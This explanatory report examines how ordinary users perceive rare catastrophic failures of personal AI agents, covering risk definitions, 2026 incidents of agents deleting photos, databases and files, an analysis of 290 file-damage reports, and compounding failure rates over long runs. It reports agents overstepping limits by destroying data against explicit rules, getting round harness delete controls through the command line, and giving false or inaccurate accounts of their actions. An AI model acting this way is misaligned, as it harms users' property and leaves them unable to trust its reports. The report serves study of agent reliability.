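# How ordinary users perceive and accept rare catastrophic failures of personal AI agents

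## Personal AI agents and what counts as a catastrophic failure

A personal AI agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to answer one person's questions and act on their accounts, files or money. A chatbot can describe flights to Chicago, while an agent can also buy the ticket, put it in the calendar and write to the hotel.

Several large companies launched agents for the general public in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI says its agent, Dots, can schedule meetings and make travel arrangements (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). Google's Gemini assistant has a new Task mode that phones businesses, analyses utility bills and completes purchases within spending caps, Newsroom America reported in November. *Your AI agent will run your errands* (MK) also describes OpenClaw, Hermes and Gemini Spark, which read email and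 shop for their users. Other entrants include Meta's Muse and the start-up Instinct. The Economist, in *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy* (2026), judged that the era of personal agents may at last have arrived.

Nearly everything these agents do is harmless, but a few of their actions cause serious losses. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes (Tom's Hardware, *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*). The files survived because there was a copy on Dropbox, a storage service.

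### Actions, runs and permission prompts

An agent affects the world by calling tools, which are operations that other services offer, such as reading an email, transferring funds or deleting a file. Each operation is one action, though papers on long tasks often call it a step. Yan (2026) points out in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that an agent can find new tools while it works, and that no central authority checks that a tool's name and description match its effects.

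A run is everything the agent does to carry out one request. An agent asked to "sort out my trip" might search the inbox for dates, read the calendar, compare fares in a browser, pay for a ticket, save the receipt and email a colleague. Only the payment and the email reach anyone else, but every action adds a chance for something to go wrong.

For an experiment, Yan scripted a day of 18 actions by an AI agent, with inbox and calendar tasks in the morning, a trip to the airport in the afternoon and tidying up in the evening. The user's stated goals required 11 of them. The other seven were overreach, meaning actions beyond what the user asked for or authorised. For example, the agent permanently deleted an old work timesheet, read private messages and posted publicly that the user was travelling.

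Before some actions, the agent stops and shows a permission prompt, a message asking the user to allow or refuse the action. The system's design determines which actions trigger a prompt. Some systems ask about every action. In others, a second model reviews each action and passes only the doubtful ones to the user, or the user writes standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for whole categories, such as spending money or deleting things. Such rules can easily leave gaps. In the version of Yan's day that used them, five of the 18 actions fell outside every category and went ahead without a prompt.

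An approval prompt matters because it gives a person the chance to stop a mistake. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes assistants, whose output a human approves before it takes effect, from systems whose output is the final action. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts without approval. A personal agent can work both ways in a single run, taking most actions unattended and asking the user about one or two.

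### Severity, recoverability and other people

A catastrophic failure of a personal agent is an action that causes its user severe harm that is hard or impossible to reverse, such as losing a thesis or emptying an account. The term does not refer to disasters for society. It also differs from overreach, which means doing something the user didn't request and may be harmless, as when an agent calls the airport unasked. An agent can also fail catastrophically without overreaching, for example by paying the wrong person while carrying out a task its user set.

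Whether a failure is catastrophic depends first on how severe it is for the user, since a 500-dollar mistake that is a nuisance to one household could leave another unable to pay rent. It also depends on whether anyone can undo the action, and how much money or effort that would take. Finally, it depends on whether other people see or suffer the result, which can make the harm worse and harder to reverse.

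Suppose an agent books a restaurant for Thursday instead of Friday. The user can cancel, perhaps for a small fee, and if nobody notices until Friday evening the party eats somewhere else. By then the mistake is beyond repair in the strict sense, since Thursday has gone. It still isn't catastrophic, because so little was at stake. (A wedding dinner for eighty with a deposit would be another matter.)

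Suppose the agent deletes a folder holding five years of family photographs, and a backup exists. The potential loss is severe, but the user actually loses only an hour restoring files, plus whatever changed since the last copy. This is a near miss, like Baude's case, as long as the user notices before the backup expires and the agent had no access to the backup.

If the same folder had no backup, the failure would be catastrophic, even though the agent issued the same command on the same files and a log of its actions would look identical. Counting catastrophes therefore requires knowing what was in the folders and who had copies, as well as how many deletions were wrong.

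Recoverability also comes in more grades than yes and no. Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024), in *From Interaction to Impact*, held workshops with 12 experts at a large technology company to classify the effects of actions on a phone. They began with three grades of reversibility and ended with five:

- a single step undoes the action at once;
- undoing it takes several steps;
- undoing it takes several steps within a time limit, as with a messaging app that lets the sender retract a message for two minutes;
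- the difficulty depends on the stage, as with an order before and after it ships;
- undoing it takes outside help, as when customer service restores a deleted account.

Even the lowest grade assumes that someone else can reverse the action, so the scale has no grade for losing photographs that exist nowhere else. The experts separately recorded what an undo leaves behind, such as an editing history or a confirmation email, and whether the user can tell that an action worked. An undo is of little use to someone who doesn't know it is needed. In the experts' example, an app fails to switch off a garden watering system, and the owner finds out from the water bill.

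People find these grades hard to apply. Zhang and colleagues trained 16 annotators to label recorded phone tasks, with two annotators per task. The two chose the same reversibility grade only 55.5% of the time, though they agreed 95% of the time on the broader question of whether they would let an agent take the action alone, want to confirm it first, or insist on doing it themselves. One likely reason they disagreed about reversibility is that a screen shows the action but seldom shows what recovery would take. If trained annotators disagree this often, a user glancing at a permission prompt may well misjudge recoverability too.

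The definition should include effects on other people, such as those who receive an agent's messages. The workshop experts added a category for these effects after noting that a recipient cannot "unsee" sensitive information. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a scheme for banks and similar firms, grades twelve classes of agent action by how hard they are to undo and how consequential they are. Drafting an email for a person to send is fully reversible, while placing a hold or trading within a cancellation window is partially reversible. Contacting a customer or publishing something is hard to reverse, so an email can be harder to take back than some movements of money.

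### Equal averages, different tails

Because one action can end in several ways, a description of risk has to cover a range of outcomes. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, built theirs from three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each possible scenario gets a line in a list, with its probability and its damage, and the risk is the whole list:

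$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}$$

Here $s_i$ is a scenario, $p_i$ its probability and $x_i$ the damage it does. They added a final line, with its own probability, for scenarios that nobody has thought of yet. This line is very important for agents, because few people who ask an agent to renumber their pages would have listed losing the whole document as a possible outcome.

A common shortcut reduces the list of scenarios to one number, the expected loss, by multiplying each loss by its probability and adding the results. TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* gives this formula, then the set of scenarios as the more general definition. Paté-Cornell's 2025 account of risk analysis likewise describes risk by the probability distribution of the outcomes. Kaplan and Garrick called "probability times consequence" misleading because it equates a frequent small loss with a rare large one.

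Imagine­d agents can illustrate this. One loses its user 1 dollar on every run. Another loses 10,000 dollars on one run in 10,000 and nothing on the rest. Each run is assumed to be independent of the others.

| | 1 dollar on every run | 10,000 dollars on one run in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per run | 1 dollar | 1 dollar |
| Chance of losing 1,000 dollars or more on one run | zero | 0.01% |
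| Users with no loss after 1,000 runs | none | about 90.5% |
| Users who have lost 10,000 dollars or more after 1,000 runs | none | about 9.5% |

Tail risk is the part of total risk that comes from very unlikely, very bad outcomes. All of the second agent's risk is tail risk, while the first agent has none. After a thousand runs, everyone using the first agent has lost 1,000 dollars and knows it. Nine in ten users of the second agent have seen no failures, and the rest have each lost at least 10,000 dollars.

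The difference nearly disappears for anyone who covers the losses of many users. Over a million runs of each agent, a company that refunded every loss would pay 1 million dollars for the first and, with about 95% probability, between 0.8 and 1.2 million for the second. Expected loss is a sensible guide for that company but a poor one for a single user, who cannot spread a 10,000-dollar loss over a million runs and may not have the money.

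Scores for real agents have the same problem. Rabanser and colleagues compute a safety score by multiplying how often an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of its violations, then subtracting the result from 1. Severity weights range from 0.25 for low to 1 for high. An agent that commits a minor violation on 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a severe violation on 1%. They credit the practice of multiplying frequency by severity to Kaplan and Garrick, who argued against it. However, they recognise the danger of averaging. They call safety violations a "tail phenomenon" and keep the safety score out of their overall reliability figure so that good behaviour elsewhere cannot hide rare severe harm.

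Financial losses are also the easiest to compare. An agent can lose its user's money, delete their files and end a friendship, and there is no obvious common unit for measuring these harms. Kaplan and Garrick allowed for this by letting damage have several dimensions. They wrote that these can be combined into one number, but that doing so loses a great deal of information.

### Likelihood, belief, use and consent

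Suppose the second agent is on sale. We can ask four questions about it: how often it loses 10,000 dollars, how often its users think it does, whether they keep using it, and whether they would agree to use it if they knew the odds. People often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another.

The actual rate of catastrophic failure depends on the agent and the conditions it works in, and repeated trials can in principle measure it. Kaplan and Garrick call this measurable rate a "frequency" and reserve "probability" for a state of knowledge, such as a user's belief about the rate. They hold that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same probability. On that view, a user who puts the danger near zero after a thousand clean runs may be reasoning soundly, even if a developer who has seen millions of runs reaches a different estimate.

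Continued use is weaker evidence of consent than it looks. Kaplan and Garrick describe a case in Los Angeles in which some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If anyone had asked him whether reaching in was risky, he would have said "Of course not". An observer who watched him collect his post every morning could have concluded that he accepted the risk of snakebite, but he didn't know about the snake. Researchers distinguish revealed acceptance, which is what people's behaviour suggests they tolerate, from stated acceptance, which is what they say they would tolerate. When most users have never encountered a hazard, revealed acceptance may reflect only their lack of experience with it.

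Telling users the odds would help, but the odds alone do not determine whether a risk is acceptable. Kaplan and Garrick argue that no risk is acceptable in isolation, since a rational person takes one on only for the benefits that come with it. Even then, the risk is unacceptable if the same benefit is available with less danger, or if a small expense would reduce the risk. So the question "would you accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing your files?" is incomplete. A user might accept that risk from an agent that saves five hours a week, then reject it on learning that the agent's maker could have added an automatic backup for a few cents.

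Similarly, a click on "allow" shows only that the user agreed to the action as the prompt described it, not necessarily to what the action went on to do.

### Ordinary users and programmers

An ordinary user is someone who lets an agent handle their own mail, files and purchases and does not make software for a living. Yan studied this group by recruiting US residents aged 18 to 90 through the testing service UserTesting and excluding anyone who worked in the software industry. Much of the other evidence on how people behave with agents comes from programmers, who were early and heavy users of coding agents.

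There are good reasons to doubt that programmers' habits carry over to other users. A programmer can often read the command in a permission prompt and tell what it will do. Other users have to judge whether an action will spend, publish or delete something from tool names that, as Yan notes, don't express those consequences. Programmers also tend to work on things that are easy to undo. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* classes opening a pull request (a proposed change to code that waits for review) as reversible, and even merging the change as semi-reversible. An email, by contrast, takes effect as soon as it is sent. Reviewing work before it takes effect is also already part of a programmer's job, which Rabanser and colleagues give as the reason coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability.

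The direction of the bias is less clear. Programmers might be more relaxed than other people because their mistakes are easier to reverse, or more wary because they have seen more software fail.

Another doubt is whether paid testers react to failures as they would if they had something to lose. Yan's participants received 10 dollars for supervising a simulated agent for about 11 minutes. The agent touched no real accounts, so participants who let it delete the timesheet lost nothing.

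## What reported incidents show

The people in news stories about agents had real files at stake, unlike Yan's testers, and several published accounts of what they asked for and what the agent did. These accounts are good evidence of how such failures happen, but not of how often they occur.

### Five cases from 2026

In February the investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for desktop computers, to organise his wife's desktop. He had allowed it to delete temporary Office files, according to Particle.news' *VC Says Anthropic's Claude Agent Deleted 15 Years of Family Photos*. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC* quotes a screenshot in which the agent then reported that its script had run a delete command on a supposedly empty folder that actually held her photos. The folder contained 15 years of family pictures, more than 15,000 according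 to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*. The command bypassed the Trash, iCloud (Apple's online storage) had already synced the change, and the couple had no separate backup. Apple's support staff then told Davidov about an iCloud feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days, and the photos were recovered. He advised others not to let the agent touch "anything that is hard to repair".

The April case involved PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. Its coding agent, Cursor, was running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent deleted the entire customer database in nine seconds while doing a routine task, according to Mallett (2026) in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*. The founder, Jer Crane, published the agent's explanation that it had tried to fix a login credential mismatch and that nobody had asked it to delete anything. Rental firms lost access to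 their bookings during a 30-hour outage. The cloud provider, Railway, at first indicated that it could recover neither the database nor any backups. It later restored the data and broadened its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. Crane blamed the whole industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it builds safeguards.

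In September a developer, whom the agent addressed as Craig, was using Claude Code to repair software that analyses stock-options data. According to a Ukrainian account, InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), he had told it to copy the files it needed, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten repair jobs went well. The eleventh was to rebuild the test copy. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, reports that an existing script could not refresh the copy, so the agent wrote a new script to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead somewhere else on the disk, and the script followed them into the originals. In 103 seconds it deleted 55,550 files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old copy and 48,218 were Craig's working files.

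The script also wrecked the project's Git history, the record of earlier versions that programmers use to undo changes, and Craig had no current copy elsewhere. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the history as unrecoverable. Craig's Reddit post about the loss drew more than 1,400 replies in five days, many scolding him for having no remote backup, but it has since disappeared. The only evidence for the case is his own account, and Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

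The evidence for the October case is weaker still. The Swedish edition of the competition show *The Challenge* lost its finished edit weeks before release. Unnamed sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor" instead. The backup system had also failed, so the producers had to cut the season again from the surviving raw footage.

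Of the reported incidents, William Baude's loss of a syllabus in November is the closest to ordinary use. He left Claude updating the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. Afterwards he found a message that described the deleted syllabus and notes as impossible to restore, though Dropbox still had copies. PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły* (2026) reproduces the message in Polish. Tom's Hardware reported that Baude posted the story as a public service announcement.

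### Causes in 290 reports of file damage

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected a broader sample of 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. They excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action. They found 205 of the reports on GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs, and the rest on social media, product forums, blogs and a US government list of software vulnerabilities. The people reporting were therefore mostly programmers or security researchers, and the products were mostly coding agents.

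Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent, and 83 describe a flaw without showing that it hurt anyone. The researchers labelled the first 100 by hand to settle their categories, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

Overwriting accounted for 44% of the incidents and attacks, and deletion for 39%. The rest were leaks of secrets such as passwords. An overwritten file keeps its name and location, so its owner may take longer to notice the loss. Among the cases where a report made clear whether recovery was possible, 40% could not be fully repaired, 29% took substantial effort to fix, and 31% were easy to fix.

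Zhong and colleagues traced the causes to the model, the software around it and the user's review of its actions, often to more than one of these in the same report. The model was a contributing cause in 168 reports. Sometimes it pursued the wrong goal, as when an agent deleted files that its user wanted archived. Sometimes a small error in a command caused great damage, as when an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and wiped the user's home directory, because an unquoted tilde is shorthand for that directory. In 56 reports the model failed to follow an explicit instruction. In half of those, the model no longer had the instruction, because the software condenses the earlier part of a long session to save space and can drop a rule such as "never delete anything".

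The harness, which is the software that carries out the model's commands and decides when to ask for permission, was a factor in 218 reports. Many harnesses control their own delete function carefully but have much less control over commands the agent types into the command line, so an agent that cannot delete a file one way can delete it the other. Filters on typed commands check the wording, but many differently worded commands can have the same effect. Strict rules can also lead users to turn protections off. One Cursor user switched off delete protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

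User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports, or 36%. In 80 of them the user had let actions go ahead without approval, typically by choosing a setting nicknamed "YOLO mode", for "you only live once". In 31 the user did get a prompt, but it was uninformative. A request to run a file called setup.py, for instance, looks routine and gives no hint of what the code inside will do. (A few reports had both problems.)

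These figures cover all 290 reports, including the 83 that show no harm, so they don't mean that approval settings caused 36% of losses. Zhong and colleagues also write that people who use YOLO mode "accept the risk" because the alternative is answering hundreds of prompts per session. That may be true of some users, but a bug report that shows what someone had switched off gives very little evidence of what they thought could happen when they did it.

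### Ordinary requests and copies out of reach

The 2026 cases began with routine requests to tidy a desktop, renumber some pages and rebuild a test copy. They suggest that a user can't tell from the request how much is at stake. Baude's task concerned page numbers, but the agent could also delete his syllabus. The cases don't show that routine requests are especially dangerous, because nearly all requests are routine and most failures would start with one anyway.

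A more specific pattern is that agents delete the wrong thing while cleaning up. Davidov's agent was clearing what it identified as an empty folder, and Craig's was removing an old copy that did need to go. In another case, an agent deleted a programmer's home directory because it took the directory for a temporary backup, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*. A user of Google's coding agent Antigravity wrote in a forum post, *CRITICAL BUG*, that a command meant for one project subfolder had wiped the main drive, though both the account and the diagnosis again come from one person. In all of these cases the agent had a legitimate reason to delete something, so a confirmation prompt is of limited help, because most people would say yes to "Delete the temporary folder?"

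The damage also happened too quickly for anyone to interrupt. Craig's script went through about 540 files a second. Baude was at lunch, but even if he had been watching, he would have had little chance of saving his notes unless the agent had paused first. Written instructions proved unreliable too. Craig had told the agent to leave the originals alone, and the PocketOS agent had a rule against irreversible actions without explicit permission.

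In most of these cases, recovery depended on whether a copy existed somewhere the agent's command couldn't reach. Dropbox, Apple and Railway each held one. Copies within the agent's reach offered less protection. A synced folder copies deletions along with every other change, and Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder inside the project, where Craig's script reached it. Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'* warns that an agent with the login to a cloud account can delete the backups stored there. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* reports a similar case from March. During a server move, Claude Code wiped 2.5 years of records for DataTalks.Club, a website run by Alexey Grigorev, along with the snapshots meant for recovering them.

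Zhong and colleagues built a file system on this principle. It holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, and the agent cannot accept them itself. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes.

This kind of recovery tends to have a deadline, such as Apple's 30 days, and the user has to know that the copy exists. Davidov learned of the iCloud feature only by calling Apple. Crane was first told that his data was gone, and Baude's agent told him the same. For a few hours or days, each of them had reason to believe the loss was catastrophic, though the data turned out to be recoverable. People with a less helpful provider, or who believed the agent and stopped looking, could have lost the same files for good.

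### Missing runs and selective reporting

Suppose someone wants to get from these reports to a rate. The calculation would be

$$\text{failure rate} = \frac{\text{reported failures}}{\text{all runs} \times \text{share of failures that get reported}}$$

Zhong and colleagues found 158 incidents with confirmed harm, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number of runs and the share of failures reported, which are unknown. Suppose, hypothetically, that users made a billion runs in that period and reported one failure in ten. The rate would be about 1.6 per million runs. If they instead made 100 million runs and reported one failure in a thousand, it would be about 1.6 per thousand runs, a thousand times higher. The 158 reports fit both cases equally well. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government,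 note that researchers often have no consensus on how to estimate how often single agents fail.

The same gap undermines comparisons within the sample. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the 290 reports and GitHub's Copilot for 28, which could reflect more failures per run or simply more use of Claude Code on people's files. The same two explanations could account for the presence of Anthropic's models in four of the five cases above. Approval was switched off in 80 reports, or 28% of the total, but this doesn't show how much that setting adds to the danger. If users had approval off in 28% of all runs, we would expect roughly the same share of reports even if the setting made no difference, but if they had it off in 5%, the setting would look dangerous. Telling these possibilities apart requires records of ordinary use.

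Reporting is selective too. In four of the five cases, the story included a quotable message in which the agent admitted the deletion. Such messages seem to be much less common in the wider sample. Among reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent had responded, it recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, carried on as if nothing had happened in 68%, and gave a false account in 11%. Newer models may well report their own mistakes more often, which would explain part of the difference. But a message like "Craig, stop and read this" also makes a deletion more newsworthy.

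Victims can't report failures they don't notice, so both collections depend on other people to report them. The affected user remained unaware in 8% of the reports that covered this point, and those cases came from security researchers, mostly demonstrating silent password theft. No researcher is checking when an ordinary user's agent drops three rows from a spreadsheet. People also rarely report a mistake that took one click to undo. The 40% share of cases beyond repair is therefore probably higher than the share among all damaging failures, though some of the worst losses may go unreported because people are embarrassed.

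Accounts of these incidents differ on who or what was at fault. TV4 and Aftonbladet's sources disagree about whether an AI agent deleted the Swedish edit at all. Tom's Hardware attributes Grigorev's loss to poor supervision, noting that Claude had advised against the server setup he chose, and Craig's readers blamed Craig himself. Another developer lost a 700-gigabyte home directory while testing safeguards against deletion, and Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* suggests that an automatic switch to a different model may have contributed. Most of these explanations are compatible, because a bad command, a missing safeguard and an absent backup can all be necessary for the same loss. People tend to name the cause that somebody else should have prevented.

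An agent's own explanation is weak evidence of why it failed. PocketOS's agent produced a fluent account of why it had deleted the database, which news stories quoted at length. But a language model writes such an account after the event, in answer to a question, and the account may not match what produced the command. A log of the commands is better evidence. Craig's case is more informative than most because the script's log gives a count of deletions, which he could compare with the files that were meant to be deleted.

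### Incident databases

Two public databases are meant to organize such stories. The AI Incident Database numbers each event and attaches press reports to it, so ten articles about one deletion count as one incident. Its *Incident 1441* states that Davidov "alleged" the loss of the photographs and that he later reported their recovery, which makes the entry more useful than most headlines for separating catastrophes from near misses. The entry also calls him a venture capitalist, as NDTV does, while Landymore calls him a developer. The difference matters for a question about ordinary users, and a short entry can't resolve it.

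The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that classifies news about AI as incidents or hazards. Its entry on Grigorev, *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), has an AI-written summary that describes 2.5 years of data as lost and attributes the loss to "overreliance and insufficient safeguards". The monitor carries a disclaimer that its contents should not be taken as the OECD's official views. Tom's Hardware reported that the same event had "a happy ending of sorts". A researcher who counted irreversible losses from such summaries could easily count too many.

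Both databases rely heavily on press coverage. AI Incident Database's *Report 7028* (2026), for example, is a copy of the Tom's Hardware article about Grigorev. The databases therefore favor incidents that news editors choose to cover, and they are likely to miss a deletion that appears only in a bug report. Zhong and colleagues, who searched bug reports, found more of the mundane failures but far fewer cases involving people like Baude, because users such as law professors seldom file GitHub issues. Neither approach records successful tasks, such as when an agent renumbers pages and changes nothing else.

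## How small failure rates add up over long runs

Incident reports can't yield a failure rate, because nobody knows how many runs went well. But we can still calculate what a given rate would mean for someone who uses an agent every day. A rate too low to notice in a month can make a catastrophe more likely than not within a year.

### From one action to a year of actions

Suppose every action has the same small chance $p$ of causing a catastrophic failure, and the outcome of one action has no effect on the others. One action then goes safely with probability $1-p$, and $n$ actions all go safely with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one catastrophe is what remains:

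$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

When $p$ is small, $1-p$ is almost exactly $e^{-p}$, which gives a handier version:

$$P(\text{at least one}) \approx 1-e^{-np}$$

An agent that takes $n$ actions, each with probability $p$ of causing a catastrophe, causes $np$ catastrophes on average. Doubling the number of actions therefore raises this average as much as doubling the risk of each action.

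An agent that performs 200 actions a day performs 73,000 a year. Yan's scripted day had only 18, but an agent that opens files and searches the web for a busy person could quickly reach 200. The figure of 200 and the failure rates in the table are illustrative, not measurements of any real agent.

| Chance of catastrophe per action | After one day | After 30 days | After one year | After ten years |
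|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 45% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 5.8% | 52% | 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.02% | 0.6% | 7% | 52% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.002% | 0.06% | 0.7% | 7% |

At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, about 94% of users get through their first month without a catastrophe, but only 48% get through the year. Multiplying 73,000 by 1 in 100,000 gives 0.73, the average number of catastrophes per user. The share of users affected is lower, at 52%, because some users have more than one catastrophe. About 35% have exactly one and 17% have more. At 1 in a million, the average is 0.073 and the share affected is 7.0%, so the two figures are nearly equal.

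A failure rate of one in a million is safe for a single action, but if a million people used such an agent at this pace, about 70,000 of them would suffer a catastrophic failure each year. To keep one user's yearly chance below 1%, a developer would need a rate below about 1 in 7.3 million per action. Users can't learn much from a month without trouble about which row of the table applies to them, and people may also misjudge how such chances accumulate.

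### Ord's half-life for AI agents

The hazard rate is the chance of failing at the next step, given no failure so far. It is constant in the example above, so an agent that has run for eleven months without failing is as likely to fail at its next action as a new one. A constant hazard rate gives the agent a half-life, like that of a radioactive element. At 1 in 100,000 per action, the half-life is about 69,000 actions, or 347 days. Half of all users reach that point without a failure, and half of those get through the next 347 days.

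Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, applied the same idea to ordinary task failures. His data came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on software tasks and rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which a fitted curve predicts success half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that this horizon is a half-life. If $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

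$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

An agent's success rate halves with each fixed increase in task length. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour ones. Ord suggests this happens because a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. This would explain why an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

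The model also predicts how far the horizon shrinks when a user wants more than a coin-flip. For a success rate $q$,

$$\frac{T_q}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln q}{\ln 0.5}$$

An agent's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, is about a third of its 50% horizon. Its 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each additional "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, makes the horizon about ten times shorter. An agent that completes half of all 12-hour tasks would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about ten minutes, and 99.9% only on tasks of about one minute.

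### METR's measured horizons

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is a good test of these ratios because METR has published so much about its result. In a research note that March, METR (2026) estimated its 50% horizon at about 12 hours. Based on that figure, the constant-hazard model would predict an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, but METR's curve gives just over one hour.

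The 12-hour figure is very uncertain. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and doesn't take the specific number literally. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public, about 15% of the total, lowers the estimate to roughly seven hours. The longest tasks are also the least well measured. METR's enlarged collection of 228 tasks included 31 that would take a person at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest.

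Newer models have gone well beyond 12 hours. Newsroom America reported that METR's update of 20 November 2026 added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If all horizons keep doubling at that pace and the constant-hazard ratios hold, agents would reach 99% reliability at a given task length about 22 months after reaching 50%.

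METR warned on its horizon page in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The new tasks extend the range, but the full title of METR's account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blogger's reanalysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that the doubling time barely changed under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

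According to METR, an agent's time horizon measures how difficult a task it can complete, so a one-week horizon doesn't mean that it can handle someone's errands for a week without a mistake. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and most of a personal agent's work is a series of separate tasks like this. Its reliability therefore depends on how often it fails at short, easy jobs. METR's curve fits badly for these, and models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. A catastrophe rate of 1 in 100,000 is a thousand times lower than the failure rate at a 99% horizon.

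### Whether the hazard changes during a task

Ord himself dropped the constant hazard in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, was persuaded by fits of a more flexible curve, the Weibull:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

Here $s$ sets the time scale, and $k$ determines whether the hazard falls as the task goes on ($k < 1$), stays constant ($k = 1$) or rises ($k > 1$). The AI models had $k$ values around 0.6, and people had a value of about 0.37. People had already looked different in Ord's first paper, where they succeeded half the time at 1.5 hours and more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. With a constant hazard, their success rate at 12 hours would be only 0.4%, since 12 hours is eight half-lives (Ord's text gives 6.25%).

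For a given horizon, a falling hazard implies more failures on short tasks than a constant hazard does. With $k = 0.6$, an agent with a 12-hour horizon reaches 99% reliability only on tasks of about 37 seconds, compared with ten minutes under a constant hazard. METR's curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull but gives a 99% horizon 20 times longer. Ord concluded that horizons at this level of reliability are "deeply uncertain".

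The evidence for a falling hazard has a further weakness, which Ord had noted in a footnote to the first paper. A mix of easy and hard tasks can make the hazard appear to fall over time even if it is constant on every task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of 100 minutes, and half are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes. The agent succeeds on 72% of ten-minute tasks. A single constant hazard would then imply about 4% success at 100 minutes, but the agent succeeds on 25% of tasks that long, nearly all of them easy.

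*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that any curve like METR's that appears to show a falling hazard is also compatible with a constant or rising hazard on each task. Running the same task twice can help distinguish these possibilities. Two attempts give the agent twice as many chances to fail, so if the hazard is constant, the chance that both succeed should equal the chance of success on a single task twice as long. If the hazard rises, the single task with the same chance of success is less than twice as long, and if the hazard falls, it is more than twice as long.

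Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no model whose hazard clearly fell. The results pointed to a rising hazard for the five strongest models in METR's older data, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. The newer data pointed to a rise only when Zhao included tasks whose human completion times METR had estimated rather than measured. When Zhao used only tasks with measured times, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise.

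Even the clearer result could mean either that the agent's errors compound as it works or that tasks get harder for it faster than they get longer for people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives a reason to take the second explanation seriously. Difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, then climbs steadily, so human time is an uneven measure of an agent's progress.

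### Two studies of how success decays

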